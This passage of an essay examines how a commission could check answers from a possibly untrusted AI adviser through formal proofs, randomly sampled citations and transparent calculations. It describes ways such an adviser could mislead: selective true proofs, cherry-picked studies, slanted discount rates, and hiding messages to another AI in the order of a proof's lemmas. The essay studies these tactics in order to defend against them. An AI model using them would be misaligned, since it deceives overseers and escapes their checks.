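Small errors in both code and forecasts take many trials to detect. If a program goes wrong on one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time, and an adviser that planted the fault would pick an input that testers were unlikely to try. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. By expected lives saved, Programme B beats Programme A only if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, so the members need to know whether the adviser's 1% is right. Even if they tested the adviser on events due sooner, each with exactly a 1% chance, they would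 need about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen.

Checking a formal proof doesn't require such a sample, because a single check shows whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Proofs are therefore the kind of answer best suited to a rule requiring checkable answers.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians share the commission's problem because no researcher can personally verify every result, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out. Many now write definitions, theorems and proofs as code in Lean, a program whose core, called the kernel, checks them.

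Writing such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Checking a proof usually takes little computing time. One new kernel can recheck Lean's main library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds. Very large projects are harder to compile in the first place. The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines failed for lack of memory, then succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of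 the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Kiran Gopinathan then used the Lean bug to write a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The developers had a fix an hour after the report. But according to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the bug could get past even the strictest check in Lean's own guide.

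This matters for a safeguard against a very capable adviser, because AI is good at finding such bugs. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that users can run with a single command. One comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. An adviser would now have to get a false proof past several programs, so misleading people about what it had proved would probably be easier.

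### Whether the theorem means what the reader thinks

The kernel confirms that a theorem has a valid proof, but people have to work out what the theorem means. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. The Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, because no sound checker will accept a proof of a false statement.

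A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced one into a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this kind of subtraction in place of an exact equation, which made the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof. An exact check of 999,998 even numbers found the solution correct only for 6.

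People also overstate their theorems without meaning to. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the website's review of 26 Lean files that its own pages cited as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

A moral theorem could mislead in a simpler way, through its definitions. An adviser might define "better" near the start of a file as "saves more expected lives" and prove 5,000 lines later that B is better than A. The kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would show only that 10,000 is more than 1,000.

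The best remedy is for the members, or a logician who works for them, to write the statement themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, which sets out the strictest check, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. The user writes the theorem on a trusted computer, the adviser supplies a proof, and the tool checks that the proof establishes exactly that theorem.

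Writing the formal statement can be hard in advanced mathematics. The statement of a recent theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's blogger has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. Moral theorems usually involve much simpler objects, such as a list of people and a number for how well each life goes, so a logician could probably write a statement for the commission in an afternoon.

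### Proofs in bulk

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The next day, the company withdrew three that did not. The Retraction Watch report *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's proof checker would have rejected the faulty step, but one mistake is too little evidence to compare the error rates of manuscripts with and without Lean code.

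The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the kernel had confirmed its main result.

A written argument can also differ from the formal one beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's earlier proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the kernel verified the formal theorem but not the argument that people read. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary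 mathematical writing. This general limit doesn't stop a careful reader from comparing one short theorem with its formal version.

When a checked proof comes with a readable summary, members of the commission may trust the summary because they trust the proof, even though the adviser can word the summary however it likes. They should either refuse the summary or treat it as ordinary unchecked prose.

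A rule that allows only proofs also affects which questions get answers. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly 9% of them led to a manuscript. The model could make progress on those problems, but they may not be the ones people most wanted solved. If the commission put twenty questions to such an adviser and got proofs for two, those two might take up most of the meeting.

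### Whether anyone understands the proof

People can now publish a correct proof without understanding it. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, changed its rules for 2027 because of this. *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names, and the organisers make every submission public. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the public list shows 1,665.

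Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The talk tests whether the author understands the paper, which no proof checker can do.

The commission could borrow this idea. Before a theorem counts in its debate, one member would have to explain it to the others and answer their questions without the adviser's help. This would take a few hours and would show whether anyone understood what accepting the premises commits them to. It would not show whether the premises are true, and a member whom the adviser had already persuaded might still explain the theorem well.

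### Unneeded steps in a correct proof

A proof-checking kernel rejects steps that don't follow from earlier ones, but it accepts valid steps that the proof doesn't need. An adviser can use these steps to say things the proof doesn't establish. It could include a true but unnecessary lemma (a smaller result proved along the way) and name it "thousands die if A is funded".

The adviser could also hide a message for another AI system in the order of a proof's lemmas, and nobody reading the proof would notice anything odd. Ten lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone can carry nearly 22 bits, more than twenty yes/no answers can.

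AI-written proofs already contain many unnecessary lines. Hales mentions a 2026 formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that was pruned from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. A message could have gone unnoticed in the 300,000 lines that were removed, though nothing suggests there was one.

A separate program can rewrite each proof in a standard form before anyone reads it. It would delete comments and unused lemmas, put the remaining lemmas in a fixed order and replace their names with numbers. The members wouldn't need to trust this program, because the kernel can check the rewritten proof. Ordinary prose has no equivalent check. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* suggests having a weaker model rephrase a stronger one's output, but readers would then have to trust the weaker model to preserve the meaning.

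Even after the proof is rewritten, the adviser's choice between different proofs of the same theorem could carry a short message. The members can prevent this by not reading the proof. If they wrote the statement themselves, they only need to know whether the kernel accepted the proof, a one-bit answer that can't be "yes" when the truth is "no". The adviser can still withhold a proof it has found, and the members couldn't tell this from a failure to find one.

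Unneeded premises deserve the same treatment. For *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger asked Claude for new impossibility theorems. One result introduced an axiom called Agreement, and a commenter noticed the proof never used it. Someone who found Agreement attractive might have given the theorem too much credit, and someone who rejected it might have thought the theorem didn't apply to her.

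### A proof that four moral claims conflict

Moral philosophy already has important theorems. The forum post's examples include Gustaf Arrhenius's 2000 theorem on how to compare populations of different sizes. A simpler argument of the same kind, which goes back to Parfit, shows how such theorems work. We give each life a number for how good it is to live, with 100 for an excellent life and 0 for a life no better than none at all, and then compare three possible populations.

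| Population | Members | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| Mixed | The same 1,000 people at 101, plus 999,000 others at 1 | 1,100,000 |
| Large | 1,000,000 people at 2 | 2,000,000 |

Many people find all four of these claims plausible:

- **Addition:** an outcome is better if everyone who would exist anyway is better off and the extra people have lives worth living. So Mixed is better than Small.
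- **Equality:** of two populations of the same size, the one with more total welfare, shared equally, is better. So Large is better than Mixed.
- **Transitivity:** if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
- **Quality:** a million lives barely worth living are not better than a thousand excellent ones. So Large is not better than Small.

The first three together imply that Large is better than Small, which contradicts Quality. A kernel could confirm this from a few lines of code, and a patient reader could confirm it by hand. The theorem gives people a reason to change their minds. At least one of the four claims must be false, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. A member who was 90% sure of each claim therefore has to lower some of those figures until her average confidence is at most 75%.

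She can't learn from the proof which claim to give up. Ranking populations by total welfare means giving up Quality, and ranking them by average welfare means giving up Addition, because the average in Mixed is only 1.1. But the average view has unwelcome results too. It favours adding one person in torment, at −100, to Small over adding 100 people with good lives, at 50, because the first lowers the average to 99.8 and the second lowers it to about 95.5. Giving up Transitivity doesn't solve the problem in general either, because, as the commenter points out, Arrhenius's later theorems don't rely on it.

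An adviser could use this theorem to steer members without proving anything false. Any three of the claims imply that the fourth is false, so the same proof can support four different arguments, each of which a kernel would accept. If the disaster that Programme B might prevent happens, its victims' descendants will never be born, which is a further reason to fund B if extra lives make an outcome better. An adviser that favoured B could start from Addition and conclude that Quality is false. One that favoured A could start from Quality and conclude that Addition is false, so that the missing descendants need not count as a loss.

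A designer could prevent this by requiring the adviser to present such results as a list of claims that can't all be true, with none marked as the conclusion. The adviser would still decide which conflicts to point out.

### How many moral questions proofs can settle

The forum post argues that AI will probably be worse at philosophy than at skills that people can measure, except for proofs, which people can check. Claude's three attempts at such proofs were mostly disappointing. The forum blogger thought the first result somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious. The second depended entirely on a single definition, and the third was a trivial special case of a theorem the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. AI has become much better at proving theorems since Claude's attempts, as OpenAI's release shows. But the main problem with Claude's results was the choice of what to prove, which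 a proof-checking kernel can't check.

The commenter added that any valid argument, fully spelled out, is a proof. This makes a proofs-only rule much looser than it sounds. An adviser could turn almost any moral case into premises and a conclusion, and the kernel would accept it as long as each step was valid. The rule would remove bad logic and, with rewriting, most of the rhetoric, but the adviser could still choose the premises that a particular member would find hardest to deny.

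The post also warns that training AI to be better at philosophy might make it better at persuading people of false positions. Rewarding valid proofs seems to avoid this, since the kernel grades them instead of human judges. However, a system rewarded only for validity could fill its output with trivial theorems, so its trainers would probably ask philosophers which ones are interesting. A theorem is interesting partly because its premises are hard to reject, and the system would again learn to please its judges.

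Checking the method instead of the answer might cover more questions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests finding the AI systems or procedures that do best on questions with verifiable answers, then asking them unverifiable philosophical questions. This assumes that the skill carries over, but in the commenter's experience language models had become very good at mathematics while remaining surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, perhaps because they had learned from a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning and comparatively little bad mathematics. Members who had seen an adviser prove a hundred theorems correctly would have good reason to expect its next proof to be valid, but much less reason to trust its opinion on whether to give up Addition or Quality.

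## Citations: which sources the adviser picks

The commission needs evidence, not a proof, to judge whether Programme B's method would prevent the disaster, so an adviser limited to checkable answers will have to cite studies. For each citation, the members can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is any good, and whether it is typical of the evidence as a whole. A clerk can check that the source exists by following the link, and can usually tell whether it supports the claim by reading the relevant page. Judging its quality takes expertise. To know whether it is typical, the members would need to know what else the adviser could have cited.

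The clerk's checks therefore do little against paltering, because an adviser can steer the commission just by choosing which real studies to cite.

### People trust citations they don't read

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Some participants were shown random links taken from other people's questions, which raised trust by about 0.1 points, compared with 0.4 for genuine links. Participants checked a citation, by hovering over it to see the address, on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

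Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI answers to the same question. For about 800 conversations, an automated check sorted the citations by whether the cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations predicted people's preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A standard increase in either went with roughly a third higher odds of an answer winning. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

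The two studies tested different kinds of bad citations, which may explain why they seem to disagree. A random link might send someone who asked about the moon to a page about gardening, and the user could tell that from the address alone. In *Search Arena*, the AI itself chose the irrelevant citations, often on a related subject, so a user would have to read the page to notice the problem. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also found that people miss faults that don't show on the surface. In its experiment with 4,927 Americans, reference links raised trust in AI search results by about the same amount whether the links were valid or invalid.

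The studies also differ on whether more citations help. Ding's participants rated one answer at a time, while *Search Arena* users saw two side by side and could notice which had more. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) reanalysed only the 1,534 *Search Arena* comparisons in which both answers cited news. In these, the number of citations no longer predicted which answer people chose, nor did the quality or political leaning of the outlets. Most of the benefit apparently comes from having any citations at all.

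People may correct for the influence of sources once they learn whether an answer was right. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which showing sources had a small effect on how they saw a chatbot's answer, and the effect disappeared when they learned the truth. But the commission won't learn the truth about B for a century, if ever. Displaying sources more prominently may not help either. In the experiment in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), a permanent sidebar of sources made people agree more with the claims.

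### How often the cited page supports the claim

In early 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link (Fortune, 2025). Together the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, though a wrong link is easy to catch.

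In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested whether cited pages support what an AI attributes to them. In March and April 2026 they collected 7,583 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For most of these, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for the rest, the pages contradicted it or one another. The researchers couldn't read cited social media posts, and if those posts supported every doubtful claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

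An analysis by the AI company Oumi gives a much higher figure. According to Search Engine Land, it covered 4,326 Google searches and found that the summaries' accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between October 2025 and February 2026. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*, Google replied that the study "has serious holes". Oumi's results may not conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, since Oumi counted whole answers and Xu and colleagues counted single claims. In Xu and colleagues' data, 58% of the summaries contained at least one unsupported claim.

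Newer models still exaggerate what their sources cover. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines how AI systems describe earlier papers on a research question. Three of the systems described 18–24% of partly related papers as near matches. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 near-match claims. When asked to check their own claims, the systems caught 21 of those 26 but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones. The commission could use such a check to save its clerk time, but with only five citations the clerk might as well read them all.

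### Which sources AI search tools choose

Audits disagree about whether AI search picks better sources than ordinary search. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search cited significantly more low-credibility sources. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's summaries scored 0.73 for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for the first page of results as a whole. The first three links on that page were slightly more credible than the summaries' sources. Xu and colleagues got a similar result with the credibility ratings that Aral's team used, so differences in the questions, countries and dates probably explain more of the disagreement than the choice of ratings does.

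Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an answer's sources was largely independent of whether its claims were supported. Weak sources are also hard to spot from the answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that answers resting on sources flagged by reviewers were no worse in fluency or relevance than other web-based answers. Some sources may also be written by AI. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated.

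AI search tools also show people fewer sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports an average of 4.3 pages per answer, against 10.3 for traditional search engines. Some tools rely heavily on a few outlets. Yang found that 20 outlets received 67% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 32% for Google's and 29% for Perplexity's. However, Google's summaries are less concentrated than its ordinary results. In Xu and colleagues' data, the 100 most-cited sites received 57% of the summaries' citations and 72% of the first-page links.

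The choice of sources can also change from one attempt to the next. *Ask Again* (2026) put the same questions to AI search tools repeatedly and measured what share of the websites cited in either of two answers appeared in both. The average was 85% for Perplexity, 54% for ChatGPT and 38% for Gemini. Different tools overlap even less. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes a comparison over 11,500 queries in which Google's ordinary results, its AI summaries and Gemini had less than 20% of their sources in common on average. Honest lists differ so much from one another that the members can't recognise a slanted one by how unusual it is.

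### Five citations from forty studies

Suppose 40 sound studies have tested methods like B's. Twelve are favourable and 28 are not. The commission allows its adviser five citations, and the clerk checks that each study exists and that the adviser describes it correctly.

An adviser can pass every check by citing five favourable studies if it wants B funded, or five unfavourable ones if it wants A funded. The 12 favourable studies give it 792 different sets of five to choose from.

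Suppose a study comes out favourable 70% of the time if the method works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. As before, the members start out 30% sure that B works and will fund it if they reach 50%. If they treat the five studies as a fair sample, each favourable one multiplies the odds that B works by 7/3 and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3.

| How the five studies are chosen | Favourable studies among them | Members' estimate that B works |
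|---|---|---|
| By an adviser that wants B | 5 | 97% |
| By an adviser that wants A | 0 | Under 1% |
| At random, in 70% of draws | 1 or 2 | 3% or 16% |
| At random, in 15% of draws | 3 or more | 50% or higher |
| At random, in the other 15% | 0 | Under 1% |

The 40 studies together clearly count against B. They would put the chance that it works below one in a million, though that figure is so extreme because the example treats the studies as independent. An adviser that favours B can still get it funded every time if it chooses which five studies to cite. If the five are picked at random, B gets funded by chance in 15% of cases, and with ten random citations this falls to about 3%.

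Telling the members that 12 of the 40 studies are favourable would inform them better than any sample of five. They still need to read some of the studies, because a count gives a small, sloppy trial the same weight as a large, careful one.

### A procedure for choosing sources

The commission could take the choice away from the adviser as follows.

1. Before anyone asks about B, the staff write down which databases to search and up to what date, which search terms to use, which studies qualify, and what result counts as favourable.
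2. A clerk runs the search and sorts the qualifying studies into favourable and unfavourable. The adviser can help, since the clerk can check its sorting.
3. A member rolls dice to draw studies from each pile, in proportion to its size.
4. The members receive the studies drawn, the totals for each pile, and a list of everything left out, with the reason.
5. A second AI system, from a different developer, searches independently for studies that qualify.

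The staff have to write the rule first because a reasonable-sounding rule can decide the answer. Suppose 9 of the 12 favourable studies and 6 of the 28 unfavourable ones come from the last five years. An adviser that knew this could propose counting only recent research, which is easy to defend. The members would then see 9 favourable studies out of 15 and put the chance that B works at 84%.

An adviser's search terms also affect which sources it finds. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes a test in which researchers slanted the text that guided an AI fact-checking system's search. The system retrieved substantially different evidence, although its verdicts changed by at most about 4 percentage points. The commission would be more exposed to this kind of slant, because its members would read a few of the retrieved studies instead of a verdict based on all of them.

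The cut-off date keeps out material that people plant after the question becomes public. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no such effect.

Rules for which sources qualify should rest on features a clerk can check, such as a control group or a minimum number of sites, because AI systems can be swayed by how a source looks. In tests for *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), AI research tools adopted a false conclusion 61% of the time when it came from something resembling a research paper and 38% of the time when it came from a post.

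Fixing the collection isn't enough if the adviser still chooses which sources to cite from it. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), AI agents chose sources from a fixed pool of articles. When an agent's memory included the user's preference for a publisher, that publisher appeared among its first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. The agents were following a user's wishes, but an adviser with its own preferences could do the same. Using dice to choose the studies prevents this, provided that the members accept the first draw. An adviser that could secretly make five draws and keep its favourite would have a 55% chance of getting at least one sample in which most studies favoured B.

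Drawing from both piles ensures that the members see the best case for each side, which a simple random draw of five would fail to do about 15% of the time. The draw has to be proportional, though, because two studies for B and two against would suggest that researchers are evenly divided. With ten citations, the commission would get three favourable studies and seven unfavourable ones.

The second search tests whether the first list is complete. Suppose the adviser ran the search and reported only 30 of the 40 studies, leaving out ten unfavourable ones. A second system finds 32 studies, 24 of which are on the adviser's list. If the second system is equally likely to find any study, the members can estimate the total as 30 × 32 / 24 = 40, so about ten are missing from the adviser's list. All eight studies that the second system added are unfavourable, which would happen only about 4% of the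 time if the adviser had missed studies at random. Two systems that learned from similar data may overlook the same studies, which would make the estimate too low.

### Where the procedure falls short

Choosing studies at random removes the adviser's judgement along with its bias. An honest expert might say that one large trial outweighs the other 39 studies, and a random draw of five has only a 12.5% chance of including it. The staff could give larger studies a higher chance of selection, or always include the largest, as long as they decide this in advance. But they can't anticipate everything a good adviser would notice, such as a flaw shared by all 12 favourable studies.

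A fair sample also inherits any bias in the collection it comes from. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, 12 out of 40 overstates the case for B, and drawing lots among the published studies won't reveal the missing ones.

Moral considerations are even harder to sample. The staff could collect philosophy articles on whether future deaths count as much as present ones, sort them by conclusion and draw ten. But a philosophy article doesn't test a view as a trial would, so if 70% of the articles took one side, the members couldn't use the same reasoning to conclude that this side is probably right. The draw could still introduce them to arguments that the adviser would leave out.

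## Calculations: the value judgements inside the numbers

Even with a fair sample of studies, somebody has to use the evidence about Programme B to compare it with Programme A. If the adviser does this with a calculation, a clerk can check the arithmetic but not the choice of what to multiply, and that choice can decide the answer.

### Ten thousand deaths in a hundred years

B prevents 10,000 expected deaths, but these would occur a century from now. Economists usually count a future benefit for less than the same benefit today, dividing it by 1 + r for each year of delay, where r is the annual discount rate. A death in 100 years therefore counts as 1/(1 + r)¹⁰⁰ of a death today. At a discount rate of 1%, the divisor is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70, so B's 10,000 deaths count as about 3,700.

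| Discount rate | Divisor after 100 years | B's figure | A's figure | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | B |
| 1% | 2.70 | 3,700 | 1,000 | B |
| 2% | 7.24 | 1,380 | 1,000 | B |
| 3% | 19.2 | 520 | 1,000 | A |
| 5% | 131.5 | 76 | 1,000 | A |

The ranking reverses at a rate of about 2.3%, where the divisor is 10. An adviser trying to get B funded could use 2%, and one trying to get A funded could use 3%. Both could show all their working, and the clerk would find no mistake.

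At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today counts as much as 130 deaths in a century, or about 300 million in 400 years. It is hard to see why a person's death should matter less because she was born later. One reason to discount future deaths is that humanity might die out before the disaster happens, but the yearly chance of that is presumably small, which justifies only a small rate. Another is that money invested now might save more lives later than money spent now, but this matters only if the commission could really set the money aside for decades.

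### Other choices that reverse the answer

At 2%, B leads by 1,380 to 1,000. Any one of the following choices would put A ahead, with the rate still at 2%.

| Choice | Setting that puts A ahead | For B | For A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count | Only people in the commission's own country, if a quarter of the disaster's victims would live there | 345 lives | 1,000 lives |
| What to count | Years of life, if A saves children with 70 years ahead of them and the disaster's victims would lose 35 each | 48,300 years | 70,000 years |
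| What a life is worth in money | $5 million, if B costs $3 billion more than A | Extra lives worth $1.9 billion | $3 billion saved |
| Small probabilities | Ignore any chance below 2% | 0 | 1,000 lives |
| Cut-off date | Count only the next 50 years | 0 | 1,000 lives |
| Unknowns | Leave out effects that are too uncertain to estimate well | 0 | 1,000 lives |

The money row uses what economists call the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the 380 extra lives counted for B are worth $3.8 billion, which justifies the extra cost. At $5 million per life, they are worth $1.9 billion, which is too little to justify it.

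At a 3% discount rate, A leads, but an adviser that favours B could point out that people put a higher money value on their lives as they grow richer. If that value rises by 1% a year, the net discount rate falls to just under 2%, and B's figure rises from 520 to about 1,400. Including the discount rate, the commission has at least seven choices to make. With only two options for each, there are 128 versions of the calculation, all arithmetically correct.

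### The price of a ton of carbon

Governments have argued for decades about such choices in calculating the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Much of that damage comes long after the emission. In a slide presentation, the energy economist William Hogan cites work by Barrage and Nordhaus as evidence that discount rates explain most of the difference between estimates.

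Economists often build the rate from the formula

r = δ + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the discount on future welfare just because it comes later. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review for the British government, took δ as 0.1%, η as 1 and g as 1.3%, which gives 1.4%. His δ allowed only for the chance that humanity dies out. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate, preferred values of 1.5%, 2 and about 2%, which give 5.5%, close to the return on investments. A hundred dollars of damage in a century counts as about $25 at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

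Nordhaus objected that a very low discount rate implies that people today should save far more than any society does. Defenders of a low rate replied that investment returns show how people treat their own future, which doesn't settle what they owe to others. The gap has narrowed somewhat. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) revised the discount rates in Nordhaus's model, along with much else, and reported a major increase in the social cost of carbon.

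Only part of the formula applies to lives. It includes ηg because future people will probably be richer and so will miss a dollar less, but that is no reason to think their deaths matter less. If the commission discounts lives by δ alone, B's figure is about 9,050 with Stern's value and 2,260 with Nordhaus's, so B comes out ahead with either value. An adviser that applied Nordhaus's full 5.5% to deaths would report 47, and the clerk checking that figure would find the rate in a respected source and the arithmetic correct.

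In the United States, the official value has changed with the party in power. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives the history.

| Year | Dollars per ton | Discount rate | Whose damage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 2.5% | Everyone's |
| 2019 | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% | Only Americans' |
| 2021 | 89 | 2.5% | Everyone's |
| 2023 | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Everyone's |

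The figures are only roughly comparable because they use dollars of different years, and the 2019 values may be for emissions in a different year. The 2023 range shows the effect of discounting most clearly because it comes from one set of estimates at different discount rates. Lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the value.

President Trump withdrew these estimates in January 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark (2025), the White House's acting regulatory chief, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* not to put a money value on climate damage, because the uncertainties were too great. His list of uncertainties includes future population, economic growth and the right discount rate. Better research could improve a population forecast, but the discount rate depends partly on how much a death in 2126 ought to count, which no data will show.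 Comments on an earlier draft of the government's guidance, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, describe the discount rate as reflecting "a normative policy choice made by the analyst".

The general US guidance on discounting has also changed back. *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that the 2023 version lowered the central rate from 3% to 2%. Trump then restored the 2003 version. In autumn 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told staff to use rates of 7% and 3% in a tool for estimating health benefits, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A commission that applied official US rates to lives would have funded B under the 2023 version and would fund A under the restored one.

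### A benefit from adopting a rule and from repealing it

The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the EPA's analyses of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In 2024, the agency estimated that adopting the latest standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion by 2055. In 2026, it estimated that repealing all such standards would bring anything from a net loss of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion, with a benefit in three of its four scenarios.

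Some of the difference comes from changed facts, such as the end of tax credits for electric cars. But the 2024 analyses put a money value on climate damage and on harm to health from air pollution, and the 2026 analysis did not. Two of the 2026 scenarios also counted fuel costs for only the first two and a half years, which favours repeal because the standards save drivers fuel for as long as a car lasts.

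*Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, recalculates the costs and benefits of the repeal for passenger vehicles up to 2050. Consumers lose $170 billion, manufacturers gain $864 billion, and the extra emissions do $1.4 trillion of climate damage, for a net loss of about $710 billion. Without the climate damage, there would be a net gain of about $690 billion. So someone who valued the damage at less than about half the institute's figure would conclude that the repeal has a net benefit. The EPA argued that the effect on temperature would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The institute replied that small changes from many policies add up, and that an analyst should account for uncertainty instead of ignoring the effect.

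The EPA has done the same with health. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the harm to people from fine particles and ozone. Previously it had multiplied the number of deaths and illnesses a rule would prevent by a dollar value for each. The agency's reason, quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), was that its earlier practice often gave the public "false precision and confidence". The EPA says it will still consider lives saved, according to Good Morning America. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told reporters that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented", according to Planet Detroit.

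Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and prevents 50 to 400 deaths. At $10 million a life, its benefits are worth $0.5 billion to $4 billion. An analyst who leaves the deaths out because this range seems too wide will report a net cost of $1 billion, as if the rule prevented no deaths. The EPA is right that a single figure, such as $2 billion, would hide the uncertainty, but reporting the range would show it and still count the deaths.

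### AI analysts with the same data

An adviser that analyses data also makes many technical choices, such as which cases to exclude and what to adjust for. These choices depend less on values, but they also give the adviser room to steer the result. Two experiments in 2026 tested how much room they give.

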